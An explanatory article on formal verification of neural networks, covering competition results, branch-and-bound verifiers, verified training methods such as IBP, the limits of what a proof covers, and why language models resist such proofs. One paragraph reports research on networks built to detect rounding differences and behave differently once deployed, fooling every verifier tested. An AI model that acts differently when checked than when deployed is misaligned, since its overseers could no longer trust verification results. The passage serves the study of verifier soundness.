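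In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation within a branch-and-bound framework. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 that year, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bounds with the kind of conflict analysis that Reluplex and Planet used and Bunel's general algorithm left out. Its second place suggests that conflict analysis is still useful.

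The organisers reached the same conclusion about the best tools a year later. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400, Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, and PyRAT was third again. Stanley Bak's team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck also uses branch and bound on a GPU, and settled only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN.

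Bunel has influenced these tools mostly through the framework. None of the 2026 entrants lists Lagrangian decomposition among its methods, and other groups developed the bound propagation that most of the leading tools use.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The aircraft networks from Bunel's first experiments are no longer a difficult test. BaBSB left a few properties undecided after an hour on each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 properties in the competition's version, on newer hardware and with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

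The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow the whole image to change. A large network can be fairly easy to verify if few of its inputs can vary. The networks in another benchmark have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

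Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the competition's problems on two CIFAR-100 classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters each. Its developers also contributed two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models. The developers made these networks shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters each, because transformers are difficult to verify.

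In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or about 94%. That rate depends heavily on which problems the organisers choose. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed a benchmark to show where current verifiers struggle. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and it ran out of time on about 5% of them. The classifiers were trained with a method from De Palma, Bunel and others that makes networks easier to verify.

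One pair of networks in Kaulen's test shows how the verifier's limits can affect a comparison. A wider version of a CIFAR-10 classifier had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37% compared with 83.54%, but lower verified accuracy, 60.28% compared with 66.04%. The verifier also ran out of time on 14.33% of the wider network's properties, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. Those undecided cases are more than enough to account for the gap in verified accuracy, so the wider network may not be less robust.

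### What researchers are still improving

Researchers are still finding ways to reduce the number of subproblems. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which uses bounds to cut away parts of a subproblem that can't contain a counterexample and also tightens the bounds on units inside the network. The team reported that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time on stability properties of neural network controllers.

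Others are working on the order in which a verifier examines subproblems. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, draws on a 2025 method by Kota Fukuda and colleagues that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that spends more effort on branches that have looked promising. With a better order, a verifier can find a counterexample sooner, but the order matters less when the property is true, because the verifier then has to rule out a counterexample in every part of the problem.

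## Which properties can be proved, and what does a proof leave out?

Developers can make a network much easier to verify by training it with verification in mind. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. In verified training, the loss also depends on how much a verifier can prove.

Bunel worked on this with DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's programme, which combined searching for failures, training networks to meet specifications and proving that they do. It lists Bunel among the contributors from across DeepMind.

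### Training with interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, built interval arithmetic into training. Bunel was a co-author. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives every number in the network a centre μ and a radius r, so that the number always lies between μ − r and μ + r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes them to

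μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. In the small network from earlier, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 2. The first ReLU receives their sum, which has centre 0 and radius 4, the same range from −4 to 4 as before. Computing all the ranges takes about as long as running the network twice.

IBP can underestimate the smallest margin between two scores if it bounds them separately at the last layer. Suppose the scores are h and h − 1, where h lies between 0 and 4. The margin is always 1, but separate bounds allow the first score to be 0 while the second is 3, which gives a margin of −3. Gowal's team avoids this by merging the subtraction into the last layer before computing the bound.

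The training loss is

L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

where y is the correct label and ℓ is cross-entropy, a standard loss that falls as the correct label's score rises above the others. The first term uses the network's actual scores, z. The second uses pessimistic scores, ẑ, which combine the correct label's lowest possible score in the perturbation ball with every other label's highest. If the correct label still wins, the network is provably robust on that image. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target. The team found the gradual increase in ε necessary.

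Training a small digit network with IBP took 3.5 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a method based on Wong and Kolter's formula. IBP also achieved higher verified accuracy than the slower method on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, at 32.04% compared with 20.79%.

Interval bounds are very loose on most networks, but training with them changes the network so that they become fairly tight. At ε = 8/255, interval bounds alone proved robustness for 31.56% of the test images, almost as many as an exact solver did.

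The IBP network correctly classified only 49.49% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 83.34% for a conventionally trained network. The team also trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 possible labels and ε = 1/255. Its verified accuracy was 6.13%, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing but far too low for practical use.

### Trading ordinary accuracy for proofs

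Another approach, adversarial training, runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the worst perturbation it finds. The resulting networks lose less ordinary accuracy but are hard to verify. An attack can miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss, while IBP overestimates it. Two papers led by De Palma, with Bunel as second author, combine the two approaches.

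In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) ran attacks during training over a ball at least 1.6 times as wide as the one they wanted to verify. They also added a penalty for each ReLU equal to the area of its triangle relaxation, ½·(−l)·u, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input. The area is zero for a ReLU that is always on or always off, so lowering the penalty leaves branch and bound with fewer ReLUs to split and tighter bounds on the rest. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the method matched COLT, the best earlier method of its kind, in less than a third of the training time.

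The second paper treats the balance between attacks and bounds as a setting to tune. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses expressive if a single number α moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss, at α = 0, to the verified loss, at α = 1. Their simplest example, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

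(1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP

Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses instead, L_attack^(1−α) · L_IBP^α. If an image has an attack loss of 0.5 and an IBP loss of 50, setting α to 0.01 gives a combined loss of 0.995 with the average and about 0.52 with Exp-IBP. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α for a similar effect. A third version, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss.

The best α depends on how effective the verifier is on the trained network. With CC-IBP, the best α was about 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and about 0.5 at ε = 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective and the network has to be easier to verify. The table gives CIFAR-10 results as percentages, with ordinary accuracy before verified accuracy.

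| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 70.16 / 50.02 | 49.49 / 32.04 |
| IBP regularization | 78.19 / 61.97 | 51.43 / 27.87 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

SortNet, from another group, replaces the usual architecture with one designed to be robust, and it remained well ahead at the larger ε. The networks also differ in size (IBP regularization, for example, used smaller ones than the later methods), so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss. De Palma and colleagues tuned their methods on the same images they used for scoring. They describe this as seemingly standard practice in the field, but it tends to make results look better than they would on new images.

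Researchers had commonly assumed that a training loss closer to the true worst case would produce better networks. To test this, the team ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin to approximate the true worst-case loss. The networks with the best balance of accuracy and robustness often did not have the training loss closest to this approximation.

*CTBENCH* (2024) reported significant improvements over the published results of earlier methods after retuning them. Plain IBP's verified accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.3 rose from 93.10% to 93.82%. However, TAPS, a more elaborate method, fell from 35.10% to 34.89% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

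Verified accuracy can be higher under other definitions of a small change. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites 78.1% as the best result on CIFAR-10 when ε = 0.141 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. A single coordinate can change by 0.141 if the others stay fixed, but if all 3,072 change equally, each can move by only about 0.0025, less than a third of 2/255. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with those in the table.

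The test problems have hardly grown. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses seven-layer networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. Even at this scale, verification can require powerful hardware. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 GPUs per machine to compute verified accuracy.

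### Properties beyond a fixed label

Bunel's original framework accepts any combination of linear inequalities on a network's output, but some useful properties aren't linear. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), including Bunel, extended verification to some of these in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. One such property is that a network predicting the motion of a physical system must not predict a gain in energy. Energy depends on the square of speed, so the method relaxes the property as well as the network.

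Other properties involve chance, because a sensor is noisy or the network itself is random. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), by Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, again including Bunel, generalised the multipliers used in Lagrangian decomposition. The earlier method penalised a disagreement between two copies a and b of the same numbers by ρ·(b − a). The new one replaces this with λ(b) − λ(a), where λ can be any function. This penalty is still zero when the copies agree, so the bound remains valid, and a curved λ can capture features of a probability distribution that a fixed multiplier can't.

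Branch and bound can also calculate probabilities directly. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the input set and add up the probabilities of the parts where they can prove that the property holds or fails. If the property holds throughout parts with a total probability of 60% and fails throughout parts with 30%, its overall probability is between 60% and 70%. Splitting the undecided parts narrows the range. On a robustness problem for the aircraft networks, the method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

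The same method can check whether a hiring network approves disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones. The proof depends on an assumed distribution of applicants, so it may not apply if real applicants are distributed differently.

All these specifications cover only part of what a network should do. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024), Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues chose a task they could specify completely. Compressed sensing means recovering a list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries, or in a harder version only the sign of that sum. The team trained networks for lists of up to 50 entries, and a verifier automatically proved that the networks recover these sparse lists correctly. The proof covers every input in the task's specification, rather than small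 balls around test examples. Fifty entries is a modest size, and few neural network tasks have such an exact definition of a correct answer.

### What one proof covers

Suppose a verifier has proved that a CIFAR-10 classifier labels a particular photograph "frog" for every perturbation up to 2/255. The proof doesn't apply to another photograph, even of the same frog. A verified accuracy of 63.78% means the verifier found separate proofs for 63.78% of the test images, and each new image needs its own. The correct label for a new image is usually unknown, so the verifier can prove only that the network's answer, which could be wrong, stays the same for every perturbation up to 2/255.

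The proof also doesn't cover larger changes. Darkening the photograph by 5% changes a pixel of brightness 0.8 by 0.04, about five times the limit. Moving the frog one pixel to the left can change some pixels by much more. A verifier can check sets of brightness changes or shifts, but someone has to specify each set and run the verifier again.

Even inside the ball, the proof shows only that the "frog" score stays highest, not that the network recognises frogs. The network might rely on the green background, and a classifier that labels every image "frog" would pass for every frog photograph at any ε. Its verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%, because one test image in ten shows a frog. Similarly, an aircraft network proved never to advise "clear of conflict" in a dangerous position could still recommend turning the wrong way. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behaviour is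 often hard to state precisely, and suggest that future systems might learn specifications from partial descriptions and human feedback.

A timeout leaves the property undecided, and how often this happens depends on the verifier as well as the network. De Palma and colleagues tested several branching rules on networks trained with IBP regularization, with a limit of 30 minutes per property. On one of these networks, at ε = 2/255, their new rule left 5.70% of the properties undecided, compared with 11.66% for the rule from BaBSR, Bunel's 2020 verifier.

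### When the verifier is wrong

A sound algorithm can still give a wrong answer if its implementation has bugs or rounding errors. In Bunel's experiments, a baseline called BlackBox passed the network's equations to the Gurobi solver without adapting them to neural networks. On the vehicle-collision problems, it correctly reported that several properties were false, but the team found that its counterexamples didn't violate them.

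Bunel and colleagues traced the errors to large constants in the on/off description of each ReLU. The solver accepts tiny violations of its constraints, and a large constant magnifies them. For example, if a ReLU's output may be at most 10,000·d and the solver treats d = 0.00001 as zero, the output can be 0.1 when it should be 0. BlackBox also stopped as soon as it found an output of zero, where a small error is enough to change the result. MIPplanet avoided the problem because it kept minimising until the output was clearly negative.

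Reluplex reported counterexamples for several TwinStream networks, even though every TwinStream property is true by construction. Bunel and colleagues counted those cases as unsolved.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false "verified" result is harder to catch, because there is no single input to test. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Zhou and colleagues addressed this by training networks to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks were unlikely to find. Any verifier that declares the property true for one of these networks must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

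Rounding also means that the deployed network may not compute exactly what the verifier analysed. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and software add up a network's numbers in different orders. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in the deployed system. These networks could mislead every verifier they tested. They designed the networks to deceive, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary proofs usually fail. The result matters most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

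One response is to prove that the verifier's own code is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes a robustness checker whose developers did this. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 on the overall size of the change, they reached a verified accuracy of about 95.4%, which is 0.3 percentage points below the best result from unverified programs. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-10, and they suspect this is because the simple networks they used had limited capacity.

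### Why a narrow proof is still useful

Despite these limits, a correct proof rules out every attack within its specification, including attacks nobody has invented. Testing can't do this. Gowal and colleagues ran a strong gradient-based attack on an image of a handwritten eight, with ε = 0.1. They ran it for 200 steps from each of ten starting points, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed changes found an image that the network classified as a two. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that seemed robust to weak attacks had almost no accuracy against stronger ones.

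Testing can cover situations that nobody knows how to specify for a proof. Kohli's team searched for mazes where trained navigation agents would fail. The agents performed as well as people on average, and random tests almost never exposed a serious weakness, but the search found surprisingly simple mazes where the agents almost always failed.

### Proofs for language models

No known proof of this kind covers the general behaviour of any of today's large language models. Size is one obstacle, since even the transformers in the 2026 verification competition were tiny by comparison. Text also has no natural equivalent of a perturbation ball, because a word can't change by 2/255. A verifier could allow small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, but most of the resulting inputs would not correspond to any text. Checking every possible prompt is as impractical as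 checking every possible image.

Even with a fast enough verifier, developers would need a precise specification. "Never help someone build a weapon" isn't an inequality on the model's output scores, and whether an answer helps can depend on what the person already knows.

Some researchers instead offer statistical guarantees for language models. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues sample prompts that differ in the demographic group they mention, and calculate high-confidence limits on how often the answers are biased. These limits apply to prompts drawn from the chosen distribution but, unlike a formal proof, don't rule out a biased answer to any particular prompt.

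AI systems are getting better at proofs about ordinary programs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a programming benchmark. But Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, notes that verified code is still so expensive that companies rarely use it in production. A proof about a program shows that written instructions meet a specification, but a proof about a neural network must cover behaviour that the network learned from data.
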